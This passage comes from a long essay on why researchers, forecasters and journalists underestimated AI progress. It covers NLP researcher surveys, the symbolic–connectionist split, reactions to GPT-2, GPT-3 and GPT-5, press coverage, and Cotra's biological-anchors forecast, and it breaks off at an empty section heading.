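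Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, took the opposite view in 2020. He expected visible warnings, such as self-driving cars and AI doctors, which he called canaries. A commenter in the forum thread *New article from Oren Etzioni* objected that canaries help only if they come well before AGI. People also have to agree that a warning has occurred, and despite Waymo's taxis, it is still possible to argue that self-driving cars have not really arrived.

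ChatGPT came closer to being a fire alarm than Yudkowsky had thought possible. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected human-level machines more than a decade sooner than those surveyed in 2022. In May 2023 Hinton and many other well-known researchers signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction, and within two weeks the UN Secretary-General had cited it. Gwern had predicted that the large companies would be too frightened of bad publicity to release such models, and he later added a note to his 2022 essay calling that prediction his most important mistake. He compared ChatGPT to Sputnik and said that nobody, even at OpenAI, had expected the reaction. ChatGPT made AGI a respectable subject, but a fire alarm also gets people to agree about what to do next, and researchers still disagree about whether AGI is near, far off or already here.

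### What researchers wrote and what they believed

The published literature leaned towards caution. Samuel Bowman of New York University collected examples in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. In one, two researchers showed in 2017 that small additions to a passage, which would not fool a human reader, greatly lowered the scores of reading-comprehension programs. The best program they studied scored 81 on the ordinary test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer program scored 89 and 69, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

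Bowman also examined ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one set of Winograd schemas, while a newer model that researchers could have tested in much the same way scored 96%. A careful reader of this literature would therefore have compared the successes of the newest models with the failures of much older ones.

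Bowman thinks researchers were often reacting against hype, and that some may have hoped to discourage companies from using harmful systems. Published research can also be years out of date without anyone hiding an opinion, because careful analysis takes time and using an older model makes it easier to check earlier results.

The best direct evidence about hidden opinions comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, including Bowman. In May and June 2022 they asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with about thirty contentious statements, and then what share of the field would agree, in bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5%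 of those eligible.

One statement was that existing techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field, given all the data and compute that might become available this century. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree, but only 17% did, the largest gap in the survey. About half thought that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and about half thought that some would require assumptions designed into the system by experts. Respondents underestimated support for both views. 72% thought the field was focusing too much on scale.

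The survey found that fewer researchers believed in scaling than their colleagues expected, which is the opposite of what it would have found if researchers had secretly believed in scaling and kept quiet about it. The pluralistic ignorance was among the doubters, who didn't realise how large a majority they were. Gwern had complained in the same season that scaling was "still a minority paradigm" whose opponents imagined themselves to be the powerless minority, and the survey supports him on this point. The survey's coarse answer bands can't explain the gap, because Michael and colleagues counted anyone who correctly chose the lowest band as guessing 10%.

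The statement was extreme, however. A person could expect larger models to write software and pass professional exams and still deny that existing techniques would solve *any* important problem. Respondents were more likely to agree with milder statements: 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, and 73% thought that automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The sample was 73% academic, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter. Enthusiasts for scaling were loud there, which could be one reason why respondents overestimated how many enthusiasts there were.

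The 2022 survey suggests that most doubts about scaling were sincere by the time of GPT-3, though it can't show what people privately thought in 2012, when the stigma was stronger. Reputation may still have helped produce those sincere doubts, because a student whose teachers never take an idea seriously may never come to believe it.

### Whether this was groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of disastrous decisions such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He was describing a small, close-knit group that has to make a decision together, often under stress and with a leader whose preference everyone knows. He listed eight symptoms, and AI research before ChatGPT matches them only in part:

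| Janis's symptom | AI researchers |
|---|---|
| A feeling of invulnerability | Absent: 30% of the 2022 respondents expected funding and jobs in their field to halve within ten years |
| Certainty of the group's own morality | Little sign of it |
| Explaining warnings away together | Partly: many decided after each success that the task had not needed intelligence |
| Contempt for outsiders | Present: the "lunatic fringe" |
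| Members censoring themselves | Present in the 2000s, when people avoided the terms "AI" and "AGI" |
| A false impression that everyone agrees | Absent on scaling: respondents expected a nearly even split |
| Pressure on dissenters | Present but mild: eye-rolling and hostile reviews |
| Members who shield the group from unwelcome facts | Absent: OpenAI and others published their results openly |

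Thousands of researchers in competing laboratories never had to reach a joint decision, as a committee does, and they disagreed in public. Legg published his forecasts on a blog, Russell wrote a book attacking his colleagues' complacency, and LeCun protested openly when a computer-vision conference gave one of his neural-network papers poor reviews a few months before the 2012 ImageNet result. Their situation was closer to that of the investors Keynes described in 1936, when he wrote that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." Researchers can avoid unconventional views for this reason even if nobody suppresses dissent, as long as each finds it safer to be wrong along with others.

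### People with other incentives

Researchers also had some reason for caution, because the predictions of the 1960s had failed badly. By the time of GPT-3, many leading researchers worked for companies, where a bold forecast can attract investors and recruits. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* puts little weight on what the heads of AI companies predict, because "labs can always hype their product", even though MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, would welcome allies who think AI is close. Company leaders made the boldest forecasts of any group, which suggests that incentives matter, but their forecasts also turned out to be closer to what happened than those of most people without a commercial interest.

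The cultural explanation fits superforecasters less well. They had no standing in AI to protect, and tournaments reward them for accuracy alone, yet Planned Obsolescence records that their forecasts for MMLU and MATH were also far too low. In the 2022 tournament they did worse than the specialists. They may have picked up their caution from experts whose articles they read, but if so, they still believed the forecasts they gave.

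Huszár, Hofstadter and Todd have all since admitted being wrong, and none of them says he expected faster progress but kept quiet. But someone who had done that would have less to apologise for, and so less reason to publish an admission.

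## Divisions between disciplines and laboratories

Even candid researchers could be wrong if the evidence they needed was held by people they didn't read or trust. Specialists in neural networks knew what happened when a network grew, linguists knew what was hard about language, and a few companies had enough computers to test whether larger networks would overcome those difficulties. Few people belonged to more than one of these groups. If this separation explains the surprise, more contact between the groups should have reduced it.

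### How symbolic AI won the 1960s

The oldest division is between symbolic AI and connectionism. Papert (1988) told the standard history of this division as a fairy tale about two daughters of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One daughter was natural and took after the brain, and the other was artificial. Papert was himself involved in that history as co-author of *Perceptrons*.

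Olazaran (1991) interviewed researchers from the period for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and concluded that, contrary to the usual account, the theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* could not have ended neural network research by themselves. Rosenblatt's supporters pointed out at the time that the theorems didn't cover deeper networks. Olazaran thinks most people accepted the pessimistic interpretation of the theorems because symbolic AI already had the money, the institutions and the computers.

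The funding figures support him. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) reports that a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what the Air Force and ARPA (later DARPA) spent on AI research from 1964 to 1974. Rosenblatt lost most of his grants after Congress told the Pentagon to support only research with direct military relevance. In his last years he was working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see a mouse, hear it squeak and say what it was. By the time he died in 1971, the other two large American groups working on neural networks had given them up. In 1976 Newell and Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the lack of a specific competing hypothesis as evidence for their own, but hardly anyone then had the means to develop one.

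Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology that treats technical superiority as the outcome of a dispute, so it can't also explain why one side won. That goes too far here, because the networks of the 1960s had serious faults and nobody had a good way to train the deeper ones. But researchers could plausibly have found one sooner with more money and better computers.

Cardon and his co-authors also mapped the hundred most-cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence, linking those who were often cited together. The map split into a symbolic community and a connectionist one. This is good evidence of separation but weaker evidence of mistrust, since people who work on different problems naturally cite different papers.

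Their interviews contain some mistrust. A computer-vision researcher remembered Krizhevsky's presentation of the ImageNet network in 2012. Someone asked whether its answers would stay the same if the image moved, Krizhevsky didn't understand the question, and LeCun answered for him. The researcher's account is not very exact, since he makes Krizhevsky, then a graduate student, sound about 17. But if he is right about the question, Krizhevsky beat the vision specialists without much of their knowledge.

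### What the linguists remember

Language researchers had a similar experience a few years later, which Quanta Magazine (2025) documented by interviewing 19 current and former NLP researchers. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network that can draw directly on any earlier part of a passage when it predicts the next token. GPT-3 is a transformer. One of the inventors cheerfully told a workshop of academics that the design owed nothing to insights about language. Ellie Pavlick recalls that the audience left thinking, "This is all just hacks."

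Thomas McCoy's research team decided that transformers were "just a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas discussed the transformer paper in his reading group and was unimpressed, though his student Nazneen Rajani thought it looked like a turning point. Mooney still considers the transformer the wrong way to model language. He says he hadn't realised that a "very conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things with enough data.

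Samuel Bowman had an unusually good view of the field's progress because he checked the results submitted to a benchmark's public ranking. More and more of the entries used old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Most of his colleagues assumed that transformers wouldn't get much better than BERT without a new breakthrough. Bowman came to believe that scale mattered most, and he later joined Anthropic.

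GPT-3 came from outside academic NLP. According to Bowman, the people in industry who did the early work on scaling had never been close to that field, and the two groups weren't talking much. For a while academics frowned on papers about GPT-3, since it was a private product that researchers had to pay to use. The objection was reasonable, because nobody can properly reproduce an experiment on a model whose owner controls access to it, but it also discouraged people from studying the best evidence available.

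Those who tried the model often changed their minds quickly. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania gave it the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on, and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford tried to show his group that it was a "party trick" by giving it logic questions, but had to admit that it wasn't.

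Most of the field had the same shock when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI says that the problems many researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a large conference the following week, someone asked whether it would be the last NLP conference. Some doctoral students formed support groups. Liam Dugan, then a student, had dismissed the "completely crazy side" of the field that expected scaling to produce general intelligence.

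These people were remembering events with hindsight, and they don't all draw the same conclusion. Anna Rogers doesn't think anyone has solved language, and Bender calls the turn to chatbots a dead end. By late 2023, researchers who pointed out the models' weaknesses also met some hostility. When Yejin Choi showed that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication once the numbers had three or four digits, people who did no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly. She said it was "almost as if I'd hurt their baby".

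### Twenty-five experts and forty limits

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most systematic attempt to find out what the two sides disagreed about. In 2019 and early 2020, just before GPT-3, she interviewed 25 experts about whether deep learning could lead to high-level machine intelligence. She defined this as performing like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks, a much lower bar than the AI Impacts surveys used.

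Cremer's interviewees named 40 limitations of deep learning. Optimists tended to stress scale, while pessimists thought the field needed further insights. Cremer picked out five subjects that both sides used to support their views: abstraction, generalisation, causal models, planning and intervention (learning by acting on the world). The table covers these five and a simpler item from the list of 40.

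| Alleged limit | Evidence since | Does it still stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Putting sentences together by grammatical rules | GPT-3 wrote grammatical English within months of the interviews | No |
| Forming abstract concepts | AI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematical olympiad | Mostly not |
| Generalising to unfamiliar cases | Models can help with unsolved problems, but in early 2026 they still had trouble counting objects in a picture | Partly |
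| Building causal models that explain events | Models answer everyday questions about cause and effect much better than GPT-3, but researchers disagree about what they represent internally | Undecided |
| Planning | By April 2026 the best model could finish three-hour software tasks four times out of five | Mostly not in software |
| Learning through intervention | Models now learn by attempting tasks as well as by reading, but household robots remain poor | Partly |

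An example from physics is relevant to both abstraction and generalisation. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), the physicist Andrew Strominger chose a problem that several people had failed to solve together but that was clear enough to give to an AI. Neither he nor his colleague Alex Lupsasca expected a breakthrough. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model eventually solved the whole problem. Four physicists worked with the models, and Lupsasca also works for OpenAI, so this wasn't an independent test of what a machine can do alone. But the model couldn't simply have reproduced a published solution.

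One pessimist in Cremer's study thought deep learning suited only well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled data. GPT-3, which learned from unlabelled text, soon made that look wrong. One of the optimists expected steady progress to superintelligence from networks trained on GitHub code. Such training produced useful programming tools, though with a different kind of network from the one that expert had in mind.

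The pessimists have a better case on intervention, because they could call the use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models one of the missing insights. But researchers were already combining reinforcement learning with deep networks when Cremer did her interviews, so developing reasoning models didn't require abandoning deep learning.

Cremer wanted her paper to help readers engage with the position they rejected. The two sides she interviewed had access to the same published results, and they mainly disagreed about whether the faults of existing networks would shrink as the networks grew. Her interviews therefore suggest that the two sides did not disagree merely because they lacked each other's information.

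### What a benchmark leaves out

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces some of these habits to the AI winter of the late 1980s. Until then AI researchers had judged one another's work much as other scientists do, through peer review and slow agreement about theories. They could value a method because it was elegant or easy to explain. The American government then steered the field towards tasks of military and commercial interest and benchmarks that scored programs only on how accurate their predictions were.

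Benchmarking made progress easy to see. Newcomers could join without first choosing a theory of intelligence, and funders could tell whether their money was achieving anything. Koch and Peterson credit benchmarking with much of the field's later speed, but they think it also narrowed research. Deep learning benefited most from larger data sets and faster computers, so it came to dominate at the expense of other approaches. They call the result a monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop. They also deny that deep learning won through any major intellectual advance, which seems to undervalue the invention of the transformer.

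Benchmarks helped ideas cross between fields. A vision specialist who ignored papers about neural networks could not ignore a neural network winning her own field's competition by about ten percentage points. But benchmarks were much less useful for recognising a general system. Suppose ten specialised programs each score 90% on their own task, while one general program scores 75% on all ten without special training. Someone who compares scores one task at a time will see only that the general program is worse at each.

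Similarly, *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that GPT-3's scores on several standard language tests would not have led anyone to expect its creative writing. Gwern advised people to read samples of its output as well as the benchmark graphs. A researcher who knew GPT-3 only from tables had less evidence of what it could do than Potts had after questioning it for an afternoon.

### Who could run the experiment

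In 2012, Krizhevsky ran that year's most important experiment on two graphics chips in his bedroom, which was hardware a university could afford. The sociologist MacKenzie (2026) notes in *AI's Scale* that a typical research project used no more than about eight chips until around 2014. But the compute used to train the leading models was growing at least fourfold every year. At fourfold a year, it would have grown by a factor of about 65,000 over the eight years to 2020. A laboratory whose fixed budget bought twice as much compute every two years would have gained a factor of 16 over the same period, falling behind by a factor of about 4,000.

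Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million. Few professors could spend that on one experiment, but it is a small sum for physicists, who share machines that cost billions. Beltagy compares large language models to one of those machines, the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. His institute, which has more resources than most academic laboratories, began planning its own models after ChatGPT and released an open one called OLMo in 2024.

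Academics could have asked for shared machines earlier, but many didn't think the experiment was worth the money. Lack of compute therefore better explains why universities didn't build GPT-3 than why so many researchers expected little from it, since they could read OpenAI's scaling graphs for free.

The gap also made academics suspicious of companies. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study based on long interviews with NLP researchers, cites a 2022 survey of the field in which many respondents feared that private firms had too much influence. Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, told Quanta that scientific conversation gets confusing when some participants have a stake in a company that may be worth $50 billion. Such stakes were a good reason to check the companies' claims carefully, but they did not make the claims less likely to be true.

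### Why OpenAI and not Google

Google had the people, the money and the computers, and its researchers had invented the transformer. In October 2020 Gwern tried to explain why Google hadn't built something like GPT-3 first. He thought that Google Brain, one of the company's two main AI laboratories, was too practical to spend so much on a speculative project and mostly wanted methods it could use in products such as Google Translate.

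DeepMind wanted to build general intelligence. In Gwern's reading, it expected to do this by finding the right algorithm for each brain function, such as memory or exploration, and then combining them. It was willing to spend heavily on scaling up a good method once it had found one, as it did with its game-playing programs. Google's funding meant it didn't have to rely on a single idea.

OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind on those terms, so it bet on the scaling hypothesis instead. This required more money than donors were giving, so OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Gwern wrote that OpenAI would have lost little if the bet had failed, since it would have been an also-ran anyway.

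MacKenzie quotes Sam Altman, who has since said that OpenAI's founders believed deep learning worked and got better with scale, and that it took an almost "religious" level of belief to think the improvement wouldn't stop. Hinton's group had once blamed the poor results of neural networks on their algorithms, but Hinton later concluded that the problem had been "mainly a question of scale". Sutskever, a former member of that group, co-founded OpenAI. The company then tested the belief on its own language models, and in January 2020 its researchers reported that the trends of improvement with scale showed no sign of breaking down.

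Gwern's account of Google is less secure. He was an outsider who relied partly on what researchers posted on Twitter. Bender recalls hearing from Timnit Gebru, who then worked at Google, that colleagues there were constantly pushing to build something bigger than OpenAI's model. So at least some people at Google believed in scale, or were afraid of losing to someone who did. After ChatGPT, Google's parent company merged Google Brain into DeepMind, according to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*

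Gwern was wrong to suggest that OpenAI's rivals would respond only when it was too late. Google and Anthropic were competing with OpenAI at the frontier in 2026. DeepMind's emphasis on reinforcement learning also looks better than it did in 2020, now that all the leading companies use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

### Whether more contact would have helped

The symbolic and connectionist camps separated even though they once had plenty of contact. Olazaran quotes Newell, who recalled that in the early 1960s everyone in the area knew about each other's work and went to the same conferences. Newell called it "one big, somewhat chaotic, scientific happening". Mooney and Rajani also had plenty of contact, since they were discussing the same paper in the same reading group.

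Direct tests changed researchers' minds. Vision researchers took neural networks seriously after the networks beat their methods in a competition they respected, and Potts gave up his suspicion of GPT-3 when his own questions failed to confirm it. Earlier and cheaper access to GPT-3 would probably have improved linguists' forecasts more than another joint conference. It would have helped less with forecasting the pace of progress, because the response to ChatGPT surprised even OpenAI's staff, who had all the access they wanted.

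Developers can still build better language models by consulting linguists than by relying on scale alone. MacKenzie spoke to Lonneke van der Plas, who works on Maltese, a language with about half a million native speakers. Much of the Maltese text online is bad machine translation, and a model trained on all of it performs much worse than one trained on carefully selected text.

OpenAI's success is the best argument for concentrating on one idea. Koch and Peterson, too, regard deep learning as challenging the belief that scientific progress needs free exploration. But the American military also concentrated on one idea when it gave most of its AI funding to symbolic AI, and that idea didn't lead to general intelligence. Neural networks survived because a few people kept working on them with little support. OpenAI could risk being wrong about scaling because other laboratories were trying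 other things. If they had all made the same bet and lost, the field would have had to start again.

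## How the press and public commentators presented AI

Most of the public learned about AI from journalists and the commentators they quoted, and critics fault that coverage for opposite reasons. Some say it treated AI as another Silicon Valley fad and left people unprepared. *What the AI Backlash Gets Wrong* (The Space Lab, 2026), a short commentary without data, claims that "public perception froze around early chatbots" while the systems kept improving. Others say journalists hyped AI. Bode (2026) wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the technology industry had convinced the press to "hyperventilate over hyperbolic doomsday gibberish".

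### Topics, sources and tone

Content analyses, which record features such as topic, sources and tone across a large sample of articles, give some support to both complaints. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) studied eight months of reporting in six British outlets, including the Guardian, the Telegraph and the BBC (Wolfson College, Cambridge, *Making Robots Public*, 2019). Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives (Reuters Institute, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*). More of the sources came from industry than from any other group, and the articles often repeated companies' claims about the value of AI. Brennen noted that news organisations had meanwhile been cutting specialist science and technology reporting (European Journalism Observatory).

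After ChatGPT launched, coverage of AI on popular free English-language news sites rose tenfold and connected AI more closely with danger. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) based these findings on 5,846 articles published in the six months before and after the launch. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news emphasized caution more than news elsewhere, where journalists balanced caution with innovation and collaboration. Much of this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the generally more negative tone of North American stories. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites one study that found national pride and almost no mention of risk in Chinese state-aligned media.

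So journalists mostly promoted AI before ChatGPT and gave more space to its dangers afterwards. But the tone of an article is a poor guide to how much progress readers expected, since writers who warn of human extinction assume that AI will advance quickly, and those who write cheerfully about a chatbot's mistakes may assume that it won't. More than a third of respondents to a 2025 YouGov survey worried that AI would end human life, according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, but the public still expected less from AI than the experts did on most of the LEAP panel's questions.

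### A model too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. At first it published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce spam and misleading news. The Guardian's headline was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". OpenAI's best-known sample was a news story about four-horned, English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

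Some researchers thought OpenAI was looking for publicity. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The public argument over GPT-2 was about whether the model was dangerous and whether OpenAI was sincere. The technical paper contained a more useful clue to future progress. OpenAI had trained four sizes of the model, performance had improved with size, and even the largest had not yet learned all it could from its training text. These results were hard to turn into a headline, but they would have prepared readers for GPT-3 better than the argument about the release did.

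### Six mistakes by GPT-3

MIT Technology Review called GPT-3 "shockingly good" and "completely mindless" in a single headline in July 2020. A month later it published a harsher verdict by two academics, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 the beginnings of short stories and printed six of its continuations. In one story, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more", and that using a hundred times more data than its predecessor helped "only a bit".

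In notes published with the full list of experiments, they said they had designed the problems to be difficult and had tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the problems the game handled sensibly and kept no record of them. Six failures could come from about sixty attempts by a system that fails one hard problem in ten, or from about ten attempts by a system that fails six in ten, and they would look equally bad in a magazine. The six stories prove that GPT-3 made absurd mistakes, but not how often it made them or whether it made them less often than GPT-2.

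When Marcus and Davis rewrote the juice story as a multiple-choice question, GPT-3 correctly said the mixture was safe. They argued that nobody should rely on its answers even so, because a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That was sound advice about GPT-3 but little guide to later models. The education writer Stephen Downes argued at the time that the mistakes were errors of language and suggested that ten times more data would deal with them. He was closer to what happened, although later models had other kinds of training as well as more data.

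OpenAI also bears some blame. Marcus and Davis say it gave journalists access to GPT-3 but repeatedly put off their own requests, so a colleague had to run their tests. With proper access, they could have tried many more problems.

### Believers and sceptics

In April 2022 the New York Times Magazine published *A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?* (Johnson and Iziev, 2022), a long article by the science writer Steven Johnson, who had spent months trying out GPT-3. It wrote a competent essay on the novelist Italo Calvino, but when Johnson asked about a Belgian chemist he had invented, it made up a birth date and a career. Johnson predicted that such software could change how people search for information within a few years, and ChatGPT came out seven months after the article.

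Johnson's article prepared readers better than most, but it presented the question of whether the models understood anything as a dispute between "true believers" and sceptics. A Google researcher said that statistics could "amount to understanding", whereas Marcus said there was "fundamentally no 'there' there". Johnson added that no one really knew. This was fair to both sides, but readers could judge between them only by reputation. He also reported some measurements that readers could compare with the next model's. For example, he wrote that a DeepMind model read about as well as an average high-school student.

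Emily Bender, one of the critics Johnson had quoted, replied within days with an essay in which she told readers to "resist the urge to be impressed". She argued that people supply the meaning when they read a machine's fluent text, and that journalists should question how companies such as OpenAI describe their work. Her advice protects readers from mistaking fluency for truth, but it is less helpful for noticing real improvement, because someone determined not to be impressed may dismiss a better model as merely more fluent.

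Bender still objects to how journalists choose experts. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news of September 2026, and says that editors either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* cites earlier research that found a bias towards industry experts over academics. Only 6% of the experts in that research were women. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) also denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how fast AI is progressing, though one can still ask when a program will reach a given score.

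"Stochastic parrot", from the 2021 paper that Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others, became popular in the press. Weil (2023) titled her New York magazine profile of Bender *You Are Not a Parrot*. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, quotes Sam Altman's retort, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u." Journalists and critics also called the models autocomplete, and Salon's *AI chatbots learned to write before they could learn to think* (2023) described them as "essentially text generators". These terms describe the basic training accurately but don't establish a limit on what that training can produce. A reader who hears "autocomplete" thinks of a phone keyboard and may expect the models to be no more capable. Johnson had avoided giving this impression by explaining that the suggestions in an email program were only the most rudimentary use of the method.

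The Atlantic ran headlines on both sides, calling ChatGPT "Dumber Than You Think" on 7 December 2022 and predicting two days later that it would "end High School English". Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* lists both among the headlines from ChatGPT's first days.

### The disappointment of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman had encouraged very high expectations. He compared using it to talking with an expert with a doctorate. On the first day, its answers were worse because of a fault in the software that chose between a faster model and a more careful one. OpenAI's presentation also included a chart with bars of the wrong height, and users shared GPT-5's answer that "blueberry" contains three b's. Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The New Yorker published the computer scientist Cal Newport's essay "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much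 Better Than This?"

AI did get much better. By Todd's figures, the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026. METR had already published evidence of progress on the day GPT-5 launched. It estimated that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person over two hours, with a 50% success rate. The equivalent figure for OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, was about an hour and a half.

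Commentators were right that pretraining had stalled, as OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But they mistook this for a general lack of progress and missed the gains from reasoning models. The numbering of the models made this mistake easier. People expected GPT-5 to be as far ahead of its predecessors as GPT-4 had been, but OpenAI had already released much of the improvement as o1 and o3. On the capability index, o3 was already far ahead of GPT-4o, but it lacked the new GPT number that would have drawn the public's attention, so GPT-5 looked like a small step to anyone who compared it with o3.

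News about AI depends heavily on such announcements. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says coverage lacks "follow-up reporting" on whether a product worked and whether people adopted it. By the time this is known, reporters have moved on to the next release. Journalism researcher Felix Simon adds that reporters pay too much attention to big launches and too little to the effects of existing systems. Few reporters retest a model six months after a disappointing launch.

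The blueberry mistake was real, and it was funnier and easier to check than a table of benchmark scores. A system can improve a great deal and still make many such mistakes. If people ask a chatbot 100 million questions a day and it gets 1% badly wrong, it makes a million mistakes a day. A model ten times as reliable still makes 100,000, any of which can end up in an article. Journalists who collect errors without counting successes will therefore find little sign of progress.

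### Claims from people who profit

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect reports that another Anthropic researcher put the risk at more than 10%, and that when Geoffrey Hinton called this estimate "not unreasonable", the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire could only say "Wow. Oh my god". Linehan (2026) wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

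Many commentators saw the warnings as advertising. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, called them "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that makes a product sound powerful, and complained that journalists repeated the percentages without asking for evidence. Marcus had already written that people who warned of imminent AGI were giving the companies "essentially free publicity". Downes (2026), commenting on *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, thought the media critic Jeff Jarvis overstated his case but was "not wrong" to say that news media "lap up" executives' claims. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* similarly argues that such predictions can serve as "a perverse advertisement" for a technology. Advertising is a more plausible motive for chief executives than for a researcher who has just resigned.

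Self-interest is a reason to give a claim less weight, but it doesn't make the opposite claim more likely. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress, and knows that a company will predict rapid progress whatever it privately expects, the company's prediction should leave her estimate at 30%. She should lower it only if companies are more likely to make such predictions when they are false. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. On the questions settled so far, though, company leaders' predictions have been more accurate than those of most other groups.

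A sceptical reporter could instead have looked for evidence that did not rely on a company's own claims, such as METR's measurements or benchmark results from independent researchers. Such evidence is scarcer for the claims of 2026. METR's heavily redacted estimate for Anthropic is at least some evidence that AI was improving itself, though Jones said there was none.

### Whether the press caused the misjudgement

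In the episodes from GPT-2 to GPT-5, journalists mostly relayed opinions that experts already held. Marcus and Davis wrote their own article, "stochastic parrot" came from a research paper, and Johnson quoted researchers on both sides. It is also hard to blame the press for the experts' errors, because the superforecasters of 2021 and the researchers surveyed in 2022 made their forecasts before ChatGPT, when there was much less coverage. In the British sample at least, that coverage often amplified what companies said. Specialists could also read the original papers.

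Journalists may have had more influence on people with no other source of information about AI. The public's lower forecasts on LEAP are consistent with that, but people who know less about AI might have underestimated its progress even without misleading articles.

Better evidence would require scoring articles for accuracy as well as tone. Researchers could collect every statement in a sample of old articles about what AI could not do or would soon do, check each against later events, and compare the results with expert forecasts from the same months. If journalists only relayed expert opinion, their articles should be wrong about as often as the experts and in the same direction. To test the effect on readers, researchers could give one group an article about a chatbot's mistakes, another a company announcement, and a third a table of past benchmark scores, then ask everyone to predict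 a benchmark score due in six months.

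## Why forecasting models were also too slow

Some forecasters calculated forecast dates from figures on compute instead of relying on the press or their colleagues' opinions. They accepted that larger neural networks would keep improving, but several of the most careful still expected slower progress than occurred. Since they didn't doubt scaling, their errors must have come from their figures or how they used them.

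### From a brain to a date

The best-known calculation is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report that most people call Bio Anchors. Cotra then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an early review, *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander added that it would probably have to be about as intelligent as a person. Cotra's method was roughly this:

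1. Estimate how much calculation a human brain does. Her central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a network to match a brain, using the algorithms of 2020. Biology suggests several answers, which she called anchors. The lowest was the calculation one brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations before adjustments, or three times what GPT-3 needed. The highest was all the calculation that nervous systems have done in the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Others assumed a network about as powerful as a brain, and differed in how long each attempt at a task lasts before its result can guide the training.
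3. Divide the probability among the anchors. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she gave them 90% in total and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low.
4. Forecast three trends: spending on the largest training run, the price of compute, and algorithmic progress.
5. Work out, for each year, the probability that the available compute would be enough.

The result was an even chance of transformative AI by the early 2050s. Cotra herself moved the date to 2040 two years later.

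### The figure that was furthest off

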